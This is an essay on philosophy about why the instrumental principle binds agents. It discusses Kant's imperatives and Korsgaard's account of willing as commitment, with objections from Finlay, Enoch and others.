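# The normativity of instrumental reason and agents that pursue self-set goals

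## Hypothetical imperatives and what it would take for one to bind

Practical reason is the capacity to work out what to do, and instrumental reason is the part of it that deals with taking means to ends. An end is what an agent sets out to do or bring about, and a means is an action that helps to bring it about. The central requirement of instrumental reason is the instrumental principle, which says that one must take the necessary means to the ends one wills. Hardly anyone disputes this principle, but Christine Korsgaard (1997) observed in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that hardly anyone had explained it. Philosophers argued over whether practical reason also requires anything else, such as morality or prudence, but did not discuss what gives the instrumental principle its authority. This question arose about human beings and is easiest to see in a human case, but it now also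 applies to computer programs that pursue goals set by people or generated by the programs themselves.

Suppose a man wills to be healthy and knows that he will be healthy only if he exercises, but refuses to exercise even though nothing prevents him. Most people would call him irrational, though it is harder to say what he has got wrong. He has made no mistake of fact, since he knows what exercise does. The same is true in a more drastic case, devised by the philosopher John Broome and included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). A hotel guest intends to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the open window is the only way out, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames kill him. The illness that the first man may bring on himself doesn't explain his irrationality either. A neighbour who never exercises may become just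 as ill, and one may think her foolish, but if she has never made health her end, she does not have his particular problem, which is that his refusal conflicts with an end he holds.

This clash is called means-end incoherence, which occurs when someone intends an end, believes that he will reach it only if he intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. The definition is narrow so that it excludes coherent cases. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska and regards flying as one way of getting there can coherently decline to fly, because she may prefer to go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows that she cannot do so without causing pain need not intend the pain, though she must intend to use her instruments if she is to be coherent. A first-year doctoral student need not intend today to submit the paperwork that the university will want years from now. So the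 man who refuses to exercise is incoherent only if he thinks that exercise is indispensable and that he must intend it now. Joseph Raz concludes that opportunities to be incoherent in this strict sense may be very rare.

Naming the man's fault does not show that he ought to correct it. A requirement is normative, in the sense that matters here, if it bears on what someone really ought to do, and not only on what some rule counts as correct. Philippa Foot pointed out that a club rule applies to a member whether or not it serves her ends, yet she may have no reason to comply. Perhaps the instrumental principle is a rule of that sort. Kant did not think so, and the debate still takes most of its vocabulary from his division of the commands of reason.

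### Kant's division of imperatives

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant defines an imperative as the formula of a command of reason, which always involves an "ought". An imperative makes sense only for a will that might fail to do what is good. Kant thinks the "ought" is out of place for a holy will, if there is one, because such a will always does the good.

Imperatives command either hypothetically or categorically. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone because of an end that person wills, as in "exercise, if you will to be healthy". A categorical imperative applies to every rational being, whatever their ends. Kant notes that we can always be rid of a hypothetical precept by giving up the aim behind it. A man who refuses to exercise can stop willing to be healthy, but nobody can escape the command not to make a lying promise in this way, if that command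 is categorical. Kant also warns that an imperative may be hypothetical even when it contains no "if". "Do not make a lying promise" might be shorthand for "do not, or you will lose your credit when people find out", which is ordinary advice about one's own advantage. No example could settle whether the moral command or self-interest moved a given person, because a hidden fear of disgrace may always have been at work.

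Kant divides hypothetical imperatives into those of skill and those of prudence. An imperative of skill prescribes the means to an end that a person may or may not have, whether or not the end is good. The physician's precepts for healing a patient and the poisoner's for killing a victim are, Kant writes, "to this extent of equal worth", since each serves its purpose perfectly. He says parents have their children learn so many things because they cannot know which ends the children will take up later. He adds that parents worry so much about skill that they commonly neglect to teach their children to judge which ends are worth having.

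Imperatives of prudence concern happiness, the one end that Kant thinks every dependent rational being has by natural necessity. They would work exactly as imperatives of skill do if people could say what happiness consists in, but people cannot. Someone who wills wealth may bring envy and worry on himself, and someone who wills a long life may get a long misery. Health may not bring happiness either, since bodily discomfort has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have let them fall into. Imperatives of prudence can only be advice about what tends to promote well-being on average, such as diet and frugality, and Kant concludes that strictly speaking they do not command at all. So for the man in the example, "exercise" is a rule of skill if his end is simply health, and only a counsel if he wills health for the sake of being happy.

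That leaves the imperative of morality, which commands an action without resting on any further aim. Kant argues that because no end supplies its content, it can require only that one's maxim, the personal rule on which one acts, have the form of a law: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law.

Kant first called imperatives of skill "problematic", because they concern merely possible ends, and later withdrew the word as contradictory. According to Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, he changed his mind because where nobody has the end, there is strictly no imperative, only a hypothesis about what imperative there would be if someone had it. This fits a reading on which hypothetical imperatives address only people who have the relevant ends. Schroeder also thinks Kant recognised no single overarching principle behind them.

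In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) uses the example of health and exercise to distinguish two things called hypothetical imperatives. The command "you ought to exercise" holds only for people who will to be healthy. The general principle that one must take the means to one's ends holds for every rational being, whatever that being's ends, so on her view it is not itself hypothetical. Thomas Hill accepts the general principle but still counts it as hypothetical, because it yields no specific instruction until one knows the person's ends. Whichever of them is right about Kant, Korsgaard's distinction is hard to do without. Someone can escape the command to exercise by giving up health as an end, but he cannot escape the instrumental principle this way, because it will apply again to the next end he wills.

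### Wanting an end and willing it

Hypothetical imperatives concern ends that someone wills, and willing an end means setting oneself to bring it about, not merely wanting it. A person can coherently want an expensive car without intending to take the kind of job that would pay for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that "if you want pastrami, try the corner deli" is not a hypothetical imperative in Kant's sense, because it depends on a desire and it is not irrational to leave a desire unsatisfied.

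Korsgaard distinguishes wanting an end from willing it more sharply than Kant did. She thinks he mistakenly traced the force of a hypothetical imperative to the person's desire for the end. If someone had a duty to keep himself healthy, he would have a reason to exercise whether or not he desired health. Conversely, a desire for health that he never turns into a project gives him no such reason. Someone who finds exercise so repugnant that he no longer thinks health worth the trouble need not exercise, but Korsgaard explains this without tracing the imperative's force to desire. She holds that a person wills an action whose maxim includes both the end and the means, so if he turns against the means he may reasonably stop willing the whole. The distinction also creates a problem for Kant's account of prudence. He holds that we all "have" happiness as an end by natural necessity, and Korsgaard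 asks whether this means wanting it or willing it. Merely wanting it would produce no imperative, and willing it by necessity conflicts with his view elsewhere that we are free in the ends we will.

With willing understood in this way, Kant regards hypothetical imperatives as the easy case. He states that whoever wills the end also wills the indispensably necessary means that are in his power (4:417 in the standard edition). He calls this proposition analytic, meaning that its predicate is already contained in its subject, as "unmarried" is in "bachelor". He argues that to will something as my own effect is already to think of myself as its cause, and to act as a cause is to use means. The question of which means will work is not analytic. Only geometry can teach me that to bisect a line on a sure principle I must draw two arcs from its endpoints. But once I know this, I need no further geometry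 to see that if I completely will the bisected line, I also will the arcs.

Read without qualification, the claim that willing the end contains willing the means implies that nobody could will to be healthy and refuse to exercise. The man in the example would never have willed health at all, so the imperative would have nobody to correct, although on Kant's account imperatives exist only for wills that can fail. A few recent philosophers, including Stephen Finlay, accept that this kind of incoherence is impossible. Hill and Schroeder point instead to a qualification in Kant's sentence, which holds only "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". Korsgaard treats the instrumental principle as a constitutive standard of willing, meaning that an attempt to will must be subject to the principle to count as willing at all, even when it falls short.

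The qualification preserves the imperative but limits what the analysis can establish. Kant's sentence now describes how a person wills when reason prevails in him. The man who refuses to exercise can accept that description and still ask why he ought to be rational.

### Coherence and reasons

A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality makes it hard to maintain that being coherent just is doing what one has reason to do. A madman's strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and he intends to do it. He knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for starting the war. If he then intends to press it, his attitudes are fully coherent. Yet it would be very odd to conclude that he ought to intend to press it.

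Whether the madman has a reason to press the button depends on where reasons come from. On a value-based theory, the ends worth pursuing depend on what is valuable independently of anyone's desires, so he presumably ought not to intend to press it. On a desire-based theory, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires taken as a whole, so he ought to press it. Defenders of the desire-based theory must accept that result or explain it away, but even they need to distinguish coherence from reasons. Suppose a smoker's strongest desire is for health, but out of habit he intends to have a cigarette. Intending to light up is coherent with his plan to smoke, but smoking still goes against his strongest desire. Or suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, believing the petrol is gin. Her intentions and beliefs are coherent, but on a version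 of the theory in which reasons depend on the actual facts, she has no reason to drink the mixture.

Now suppose that the madman still intends the war and still knows that he must intend to press the button, but does not form that intention. He is incoherent in the same way as the man who refuses to exercise, yet nobody would advise him to become coherent by pressing the button. An instrumental principle that gave him a reason to press it would be worth rejecting, but if the principle gives nobody a reason to do anything, its claim to be normative looks empty. He should abandon the war whether or not he is coherent, so his reason to abandon it does not come from the principle.

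### Humean and Kantian views

The view that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality is usually named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. On this view, one can criticise a person for how he pursues his ends but not, ultimately, for what they are. Its most common form, the desire-based theory, also faults a person who pursues an end at the expense of what he most strongly desires overall. If this view is true and morality does not serve someone's ends, that person is not irrational to ignore morality.

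Hume was probably not a Humean in this sense. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. But he also held that when an action seems unreasonable, the fault lies, strictly speaking, in a false belief behind it. Neither the man who refuses to exercise nor the guest on the windowsill has a false belief, so Hume cannot call either of them unreasonable. Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Korsgaard have read him as a sceptic about all practical reason, including instrumental reason, though Kieran Setiya disputes that reading.

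Kantians hold that reason requires more of us than taking the means to our ends, and for Kant the further requirement is obedience to the moral law. The Humean tends to have the easier time, because the instrumental principle seems too plain to need a defence while an unconditional command seems mysterious. Hampton argued that if individual hypothetical imperatives get their force from a requirement that applies to everyone regardless of ends, that force is as puzzling as the force of morality, and for the same reason. This seems right, and it removes the Humean's apparent advantage of assuming less, but it does not show that there is a second unconditional requirement. In her 1997 paper, Korsgaard makes the bolder claim that the instrumental principle could not bind anyone if reason did not also require us to adopt certain ends.

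Kant calls the source of unconditional requirements autonomy, or self-legislation, by which he means that a rational will is bound by a law its own reason gives, whatever its ends happen to be. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a person is autonomous if he decides for himself what to pursue. The man in the example may have chosen health with no prompting from anyone, but the command to exercise would still depend on that choice and lapse with it. Herman (2007) explains that the law has to come from the will itself because otherwise the will would have to answer to an outside standard that it did not need in order to function as a rational will. Kant argues that a law that takes nothing from any prior end or outside authority can rest only on its universal form, and this takes him from self-legislation to the rule about maxims and universal laws.

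Two questions about the instrumental principle are still open. The first is what makes it binding, so that a man who wills to be healthy but won't exercise has failed to do something he ought to do, rather than merely broken a rule. The second is whom it binds. It might bind anything that steers towards a goal, including many machines, or only agents that will their ends in Kant's sense. Or it might bind only agents who are also subject to a law of their own reason, a possibility that bears on Kant's later remark about a rational being with no awareness of the moral law.

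## Korsgaard's account of why we must take the means to our ends

A man who wills to be healthy but refuses to exercise violates the instrumental principle, which requires taking the means to one's ends. Korsgaard asks why this principle binds him. She finds two answers implicit in the history of philosophy, rejects both, and offers a third, which she takes from Kant. According to those she calls empiricists, reason discovers what causes what, and only the desire for an end motivates anyone to take the means. Rationalists think it is simply a fact that one ought to take the means to one's ends, and that a rational person recognizes this fact and acts on it.

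Korsgaard requires each account to explain both how the instrumental principle can motivate someone, so that he exercises because his end requires it, and how it can guide him, so that he can check what he feels like doing against it and correct himself. She argues that empiricists can explain the motivation but not the guidance, and that rationalists have the opposite problem.

### Howard and the needles

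Motivation is easy for the empiricist to explain because it comes with the desire. Someone who wants to be healthy and learns that exercise brings health will, other things being equal, come to want to exercise, without needing a separate command to take the means. Hume also thought that when we discover that a means will not work, we stop desiring it without a struggle.

Korsgaard's test case is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He refuses them because he has a horror of needles. She stipulates that he has no secret wish to die young and would have the injections if not for this horror. Most people would call him irrational and say that he wants to go on living but refuses the means.

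An empiricist has trouble showing that Howard neglects the means to his end when he refuses the injections. Howard wants a long life, but at the moment he has a stronger desire to avoid needles, and refusing the injections satisfies it. The empiricist would have to show that Howard's end is the long life. His walking out of the clinic does not show this, and neither does the strength of his desires. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater, so on his view Howard's preference is not a mistake either.

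Howard's case leads to a general argument. Suppose that a person's end is whatever he most wants, and that what he most wants is whatever he turns out to pursue. Then everything he knowingly does serves his end, because pursuing something makes it his end. He can still go wrong through a false belief, as when he takes a useless pill for his heart, but that is an error about medicine, and he will change pills when he learns the truth. But he cannot know the necessary means to his end and fail to take it. A principle that forbids this forbids something that never happens, so nobody can use it to correct himself.

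An empiricist may well reject the assumption that conduct reveals ends. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, defends Hume's general outlook without it. He suggests that when people call someone irrational, they usually mean that a passing or violent desire has overcome his settled ones. His example is a footballer who, in a rage, commits a foul that loses his team the match he has wanted all season to win. Howard fits this description if his fear comes and goes while his wish for a long life stays. Atheist Ethicist (2018), a personal blog, also defends the empiricist, arguing that we can criticise our ends for how they help or hinder our other ends. On this view, Howard has more reason to get rid of his fear, through therapy if need be, than to keep it.

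The blog is right that a Humean can criticise ends in this way, but the criticism gives Howard a reason to see a therapist and doesn't explain what is wrong with refusing the injection while the fear lasts. Finlay's proposal comes closer because it lets Howard act against something that is really his. But it doesn't explain why his settled desires have authority over his fear, and Finlay acknowledges that we judge from the standpoint of someone's settled desires when we say he ought to follow them. From the standpoint of the fear, Howard ought to leave. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who goes further and calls the long life Howard's real end because he ought to prefer it has already brought in a principle about which ends to have.

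### Whether a norm must be possible to violate

The case against the empiricist depends on the idea that a principle nobody can violate is not a norm. In *The Error Condition*, Fix gives the usual reason for this idea. A law that describes what happens has no exceptions, so a piece of fruit that fell too fast would refute the law of gravity as we had stated it. A law that prescribes must allow for people who disobey, and an American who drives on the left breaks the traffic code without refuting it.

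In *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004), Lavin distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of this idea. On the weakest, which he calls logical, a principle applies to an agent only if some kind of action would violate it, whether or not that agent could act that way. A stronger version adds that the agent must be able to violate the principle, whether from ignorance or for any other reason. The strongest requires that the agent be able to violate it through a distinctively practical fault, like Howard's, and not only through a mistake of fact. Lavin thinks Korsgaard needs the strongest version, since she writes that a rational being must be able to disobey, resist or fail to follow an imperative. He rejects it because it implies that no norm applies to a perfectly rational agent, who never acts wrongly. Kant might accept this implication, given his view of the holy will.

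Korsgaard's argument against the empiricist doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it needs only the weakest version. If a person's end is whatever he pursues, then no action would count as knowingly neglecting the means to it. Whatever he did instead would only show that he had a different end. So no possible agent could violate the principle, not even one with every human weakness.

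Finlay agrees that a norm must be possible to violate, and uses the point against Korsgaard's own principle. He also requires that reason not demand anything unreasonable, and revises the principle until it meets this condition. Under the final version, anyone who intends to achieve an end and believes that a certain action is necessary for it ought, at that time, either to intend the action or to stop intending the end. Finlay finds this obviously reasonable, but argues that it is reasonable only because nobody can fail to comply with it.

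On Finlay's account, to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, and this is already to intend whatever means are necessary. It does not follow at once that one intends the particular action one believes to be the means, because people don't generally intend everything they know they will be doing when they carry out an intention. Someone who turns on the light so as not to step on a kitten may know that he will startle the fish, but he doesn't intend to startle them. He does intend to turn on the light, because he sees it as the step that will let him see the kitten. Finlay thinks of an intention as a disposition to aim one's deliberation at a target. As long as the man believes that he can see the kitten only by turning on the light, aiming at seeing it includes aiming at turning on the light. If he stops aiming at turning on the light, he has stopped aiming at seeing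 the kitten, unless he has changed his mind about how to do it.

Finlay applies this to the standard examples of irrationality. A smoker resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. According to Finlay, he has dropped the resolution, and perhaps made a new one to stop after this cigarette. In Korsgaard's paper, a woman sets out to conquer her fear of roller-coasters but walks away in terror when the moment comes. Finlay says that as she walks away, she is not resolved to ride. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks guilt and inner conflict can show that such people still have their ends. Finlay answers that people can also feel guilty about ends they merely wish for.

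Finlay's reading of the smoker is believable, since people do often give up a resolution at the moment they break it. His general argument is less secure, because a disposition can be present without taking effect. A fragile glass may survive a fall onto a carpet and still be fragile. If willing to be healthy is partly a disposition to aim at exercise, the man's laziness may block that disposition on a given evening without removing it. He would then still intend the end but not, that evening, the means. Finlay considers a similar case, in which violent passion makes someone overlook an intention he still has. He answers that this may be a lapse of memory, or that the person doesn't really have the intention at that moment. But Howard has not forgotten that he wants to live, and insisting that he cannot really intend to live at that moment assumes the conclusion.

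### Why it does not help to know the principle

The rationalist can easily explain how people violate the instrumental principle. If it is true that people ought to take the means to their ends, then Howard ignores this truth when he leaves the clinic, just as someone ignores a truth of arithmetic when he miscounts his change. In the eighteenth century, Samuel Clarke and Richard Price took a similar view of moral duties, which they thought reason could perceive much as it perceives mathematical relations. Korsgaard thinks the rationalist view cannot explain how anyone acts on the principle, because someone who knows a truth about what he ought to do still has to apply it.

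Suppose the man who refuses to exercise believes that one ought to take the means to one's ends, that he wills to be healthy, and that exercise is necessary for health. He concludes that he ought to exercise, but he stays on the sofa. He could also accept the further truth that people ought to do what they believe they ought to do, infer again that he ought to exercise, and still not do it. Saying that a rational person is someone who acts on such truths would identify what he lacks without explaining it.

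Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows the same pattern in logic. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept another proposition, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs a similar proposition about all three, and after that one about all four. He keeps adding premises, but the Tortoise's failure is that he doesn't draw the conclusion from the premises he accepts.

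Peter Railton and James Dreier applied this to action in papers that appeared in the same 1997 volume as Korsgaard's. Suppose a friend persuades the man on the sofa to sincerely adopt a second end, following the instrumental principle. Exercise is now a necessary means to both his ends. But he can will the new end, know the necessary means and not take it, just as he did with the first. Adding a third end, taking the means to following the instrumental principle, would not help either. Adopting an end usually does make a difference. Someone who normally takes the means to her ends may start bringing lunch from home after deciding to save money. But adding an end changes what people do only if they already take the means to their ends.

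The argument counts against empiricists who try to explain the principle by a desire to be rational. Finlay mentions the proposal that evolution gave everyone a standing desire to take the means to their ends, and he objects that such a desire would be contingent, while the requirement is not. By the regress argument, the desire would also be useless to the people who need it. Dreier concluded that the authority of the instrumental principle can't depend on a desire to comply with it, so even a Humean has to accept one requirement that doesn't rest on desire.

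Ralph Wedgwood has doubted, with reason, how much this regress argument proves. Carroll's regress arises for every rule of inference, so it cannot by itself show that the rule about means is special. The rule does seem special in that a new end has no effect on someone who never takes means. But this is a fact about what a person must be like for an end to move him. It shows that adding ends cannot give someone a disposition to take means, but it leaves open whether anyone ought to have that disposition.

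A rationalist can answer Korsgaard along similar lines. Just as the Tortoise's refusal doesn't make the argument about the triangle invalid, a man's refusal to get off the sofa doesn't make it false that he ought to. The rationalist can hold that the truth explains why the man ought to exercise, and that psychology explains why some people do what they ought. *The practical turn in ethical theory* (FitzPatrick, 2005) develops a realist answer to Korsgaard's challenge, and Derek Parfit objected that she treats a question about reasons as a question about motives.

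Korsgaard isn't quite claiming that there is no truth about what the man ought to do, which is the claim this reply would answer. *Metaethics and Its Discontents* points out that she grants that realism is in some sense true but complains that it misses the point. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she says that people who ask why they should be moral may want an account of what makes an action right that will leave them still convinced once they understand it, and not necessarily proof that morality is in their interest. Likewise, the man on the sofa may want to know why the principle applies to him, and "because it is true that it does" is a poor answer even if it is true. The regress also shows that someone must at some point act on the principle without treating it as one more thing to know or want.

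### Willing as committing oneself

Korsgaard's account begins with Kant's remark that to will something as my effect is already to think of myself as its cause. She takes this to describe what a person does in willing, not to predict how he will behave. On her view, to will an end is to commit oneself to causing it. A man who wills to be healthy has committed himself to making himself healthy, which requires doing whatever it takes. So when he learns that it takes exercise, he needs no further reason to exercise. If he refuses, he acts against the commitment he made in willing to be healthy.

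Korsgaard calls the instrumental principle a constitutive standard of willing. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she uses the example of a house. A house is a shelter, so a good house has a roof that keeps out the rain. This standard follows from what a house is, not from a building code or the owner's taste. Someone who claimed to be building a house but saw no reason why it should provide any shelter would not have understood what he was doing. Similarly, someone who claimed to will an end but saw no reason to do anything to bring it about would not have understood what willing is.

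Most standards are not constitutive. "Because you are building a house" is enough to explain to a builder why the roof should keep out the rain, but not why he should use local stone. Korsgaard hopes that "because you will to be healthy" will likewise be enough for the man on the sofa, without a further principle that he would have to accept and could fail to apply.

Korsgaard's account tries to meet both of the demands she makes of other accounts. It explains motivation because commitment to causing an end is a practical state in which a person is already set to act. It explains guidance because a commitment can survive a change in what one most wants. Howard can will a long life while his fear is stronger than his wish to live, and so can fail to do what he has committed himself to. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, also thinks that people have a capacity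 for choice beyond their beliefs and desires, but he understands the commitment it involves differently.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Agency*, a review of the 2008 collection in which Korsgaard reprinted her paper, notes that constitutive principles both state what it takes for something to count as an activity of a certain kind and provide the standard for doing it correctly. The reviewer thinks that Korsgaard sometimes gives a different account of where norms come from, in which a person steps back from a desire and gives it authority by endorsing it. Endorsement would be a poor basis for the instrumental principle, because Howard could stop endorsing his wish to live whenever he saw a needle, and the principle would then no longer require him to have his injections. Commitment is a better basis only if it is harder to undo, so Korsgaard has to explain how he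 can stay committed to an end while acting against it.

### Bad willing that is still willing

If taking the means is part of willing an end, the man on the sofa seems never to have willed health. Finlay draws this conclusion, which would leave Korsgaard facing the same difficulty she raised for the empiricist.

The example of the house suggests an answer. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a bad one, because houses are for shelter. We don't criticise a heap of bricks for failing to keep out the rain, because it isn't a house. Korsgaard says that a builder who puts up shoddy houses is doing the same thing as a good builder, but doing it badly. We use the same standard to identify a thing and to judge how it falls short. Similarly, the man who stays on the sofa does will to be healthy, but his willing is defective.

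Lavin doubts that Korsgaard can combine this with her view that a norm must be possible to violate. If having a will consists partly in being able to follow the instrumental principle and partly in being able to violate it, the two abilities are on the same footing, and it is hard to see why a creature with both should be committed to following the principle. Fix makes the difficulty worse. If a person has one capacity for complying with principles and another for deviating from them, he has to decide which to use. He could also comply with or deviate from any principle that tells him to use the first, so the question comes up again, in a regress much like Carroll's.

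Fix argues that people make errors by exercising an ordinary capacity badly, not by using a special capacity for error. He distinguishes capacities, which one can exercise well or badly, from vulnerabilities. A person can walk well or badly, but someone blown up by a bomb does not explode well or badly. The nature of a capacity determines what counts as exercising it well. Someone adding 36 and 18 should get 54, while someone dividing 36 by 18 should get 2. A child who adds 36 and 18 and gets 44 because she forgot to carry the one has no second capacity for getting sums wrong. She has used her capacity to add, but imperfectly.

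If this is right, an agent can violate the instrumental principle because its will can work imperfectly, without needing a separate ability to disobey. That would answer Lavin, but it is less clear that it fits Howard. The child who forgets to carry is trying to add correctly and would accept a correction, whereas Howard knows what he needs and refuses it. He may speak to the doctor, put on his coat and drive home, all intentionally and competently.

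In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard answers that a person has two parts, one that wills and one that contains desires and impulses that can resist the will. On this view, Howard still wills to live, but his fear makes him leave. Finlay objects that acting on desire is voluntary, unlike a reflex, so it can't be something that merely happens to the will from outside. The objection has force, because we hold Howard responsible for leaving, as we would not if he had fainted. Korsgaard would do better to say that Howard wills both to leave and to live, and that he wills badly because he has not reconciled the two. The refusal is then his own, and he can still recognise his fault without anyone telling him what to want.

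### One cigarette

Korsgaard also connects the principle with being an agent through her view that a person can't will an end just for the present moment, with no implications for any other time. Garnett explains that this argument against particularistic willing begins with a difference between human beings and other animals. On Korsgaard's view, other animals act as their instincts cause them to, but people can step back from a desire and consider whether to act on it. They then need some basis for choosing, which must be a principle that would also apply on other occasions.

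She applies this to ends by asking what would happen if someone dropped an end whenever something got in the way. A man decides to get fit, but on Monday the rain puts him off, on Tuesday he is tired, and on Wednesday there is something good on television. If he always gives in, Korsgaard says, he never really wills the end at all. One desire moves him after another, and his will is no different from the desires that happen to be at work in him, so he doesn't exist as an agent. Someone who wills an end must therefore also will to keep to it on other occasions, when he will be tempted not to.

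Finlay objects that Korsgaard's argument shows at most that someone whose actions follow no pattern could not recognise himself as an agent, which isn't the same as not being one. He also doubts that past decisions bind us in the way she suggests. If he resolved as a child never to make his own children eat vegetables, and has never consciously taken this back, he is surely not irrational when he tells his daughter to eat hers. Korsgaard allows people to change their minds, as long as they don't do it every time, and this may be such a case. But she then needs to explain how changing one's mind differs from giving in.

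The most direct objection is that failing to take the means to one's ends threatens agency only if one does it all the time, or nearly all the time. A smoker who has one cigarette is still an agent, and so is Howard if he leaves the clinic but otherwise looks after himself. Finlay compares the instrumental principle, on this account, to advice about brushing one's teeth. Never brushing them is a bad idea, but missing a night does no harm, so it would be reasonable to ignore the principle quite often.

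Korsgaard is best read as claiming that a person must take the means to her ends often enough to count as having a will, and that the instrumental principle applies each time she wills an end. Similarly, a child must get enough sums right to count as able to add, but any sum she gets wrong is still a mistake. A smoker who has resolved never to smoke again can have one cigarette and remain an agent, though smoking it conflicts with his resolution. The fact that a single failure doesn't destroy someone's agency would be a good objection to Korsgaard if the threat of losing it were what gave each person a reason to comply.

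This reply limits what the argument about agency can show. The claim that a person who always gave in would not be an agent explains what it is to have a will, but not what is wrong with giving in once. To explain that, Korsgaard has to rely on the simpler claim that to will an end is to commit oneself to causing it.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) contains the best-known objection to views of this kind. Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody can be an agent without accepting certain standards, someone might ask why he should be an agent. He might be happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the commitments that Korsgaard finds in agency. Trying to checkmate one's opponent may be part of playing chess, but that gives a person a reason to try only if he has a reason to play. Enoch thinks that the standards of agency likewise have authority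 over us only if we already have a reason to be agents. Finlay makes a related point about Korsgaard's claim that an agent who never kept to his ends would not exist. Many Buddhists and existentialists reject the idea of a lasting self, and he asks why someone could not reasonably choose to do without one. If we answer that people want to exist as agents, the instrumental principle depends on a desire after all, and if we answer that reason requires them to, we need another principle to explain this one.

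The usual reply is that nobody can step outside agency to ask the question, as one can with chess. Luca Ferrero argues that someone who wonders whether to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, which is something agents do. David Velleman and Matthew Silverstein give similar replies. If the question comes from inside agency, the standards of agency already apply to the person asking, and if it is supposed to come from outside, it is not clear that anyone is asking for a reason.

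Enoch replied in a later paper that being unable to avoid something doesn't mean we have a reason to do it. Someone who could not stop playing chess would still not have to care about winning, and he could sensibly ask whether he had any reason to. English (2011) makes a related criticism in *Korsgaard on Reason and The Normativity of Rationality*. Korsgaard says that a subject is normative for us only if it can answer the question why we should do what it requires. English thinks that if merely asking why one should be rational already involves following rational principles, as Korsgaard's view implies, then Korsgaard's answer is either trivial or leads to a regress.

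These objections do more damage to Korsgaard's larger project than to her account of the instrumental principle. She hopes to derive morality from what it is to be an agent, but someone told that he must keep his promises because otherwise he would not be an agent might reasonably ask why he should be one. The instrumental principle requires much less, and it requires nothing of a shmagent who never wills anything. Anyone who does will an end is an agent in the only sense that matters here, even if he calls himself a shmagent. This includes the man on the sofa, who has made health his end.

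Enoch's objection does show that a constitutive standard need not be a standard of what one really ought to do. A poisoner who uses too small a dose fails by the standard of poisoning, but nobody thinks he ought to have used more. Likewise, when the madman wills a nuclear war, his commitment to it does not seem to give him any reason to press the button. Korsgaard's account does explain what has gone wrong with his will if he doesn't press it, which the rationalist and the empiricist had trouble doing.

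Once Howard is afraid of the injections, he could escape the conflict by giving up the long life instead of having them. His earlier commitment to living doesn't by itself explain why he should keep that end. Korsgaard thinks he needs to be able to say something in favour of the end itself, and so she argues that there can be no requirement to take the means unless reason also requires some ends.

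## Korsgaard's argument that some ends must be required

If reason never required people to keep particular ends, they could escape any requirement to take the means to an end by giving up that end, as Howard could. Korsgaard argues that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone" and needs other principles that direct people to adopt certain ends.

As part of her case, Korsgaard considers two versions of the instrumental principle in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, which defends the opposite view, sets them side by side. On the first version, if you are going to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means to it. Korsgaard objects that this derives a reason from a mere fact about what someone will do. A man who is going to burgle a house would have a reason to buy a crowbar simply because he is going to burgle it. On the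 second, if you have a reason to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. This avoids the objection, but it does not supply a reason for the end itself. A man may exercise for his health, and want to be healthy so that he can see his grandchildren grow up, but eventually he reaches an end he pursues for its own sake, and the principle gives him no reason to pursue it. Korsgaard infers that anyone who accepts no other principle of practical reason cannot also hold that desiring something is a reason to pursue it.

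### The steps of the argument

Her fuller argument relies on the idea that willing an end is committing oneself to it. It can be set out as follows.

1. The instrumental principle applies only to ends that a person wills, and not to everything he wants.
2. To will an end is to give it a standing that can hold against later desires, even stronger ones.
3. A desire cannot give an end that standing.
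4. So anyone who wills an end needs something besides a desire that gives him a reason to pursue it.
5. So reason cannot require anyone to take the means to an end unless something gives people reasons for their ends.

Finlay has a good case for the first premise, though he rejects the conclusion. Suppose someone values world peace but believes that only slaughtering half the world's population will bring it about. He need not start killing, and it would be unreasonable to tell him to stop valuing peace. He can go on valuing it and do nothing, because he has not made it his end.

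The premise about standing restates Korsgaard's point that Howard's commitment to living can outlast a change in what he most wants.

On Korsgaard's argument, a desire alone cannot give an end authority. Suppose that on Monday a man wants to be healthy more than he wants to rest, and on Tuesday he wants to rest more. If the stronger desire wins, he should rest on Tuesday. If Monday's desire should win because it came first or has lasted longer, its authority comes from some view about which desires ought to count, not from the desire itself. Korsgaard says he needs to be able to tell himself why he is persisting, and that this must be "something better, moreover, than the fact that this is what I wanted yesterday".

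Warren Quinn had a related worry. He imagined a man in a peculiar state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, and could not see how this gives the man a reason to turn on radios. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, answers that being disposed to do something isn't the same as valuing it, since people are also disposed to fall asleep in department meetings. But he suspects that Quinn would not have been satisfied even if the man also regretted every silent radio he had to pass by and felt a glow when he switched one on, since one could still ask whether any of this gave him a reason.

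The argument depends mainly on the fourth step. Even if desire cannot sustain an end, it doesn't follow that only a reason can. Wallace thinks Korsgaard reaches this step by assuming that either our desires fix our ends or we choose our ends by endorsing them. He adds that a person can simply resolve to pursue something, even something they think is bad. If he is right, the argument fails at this step.

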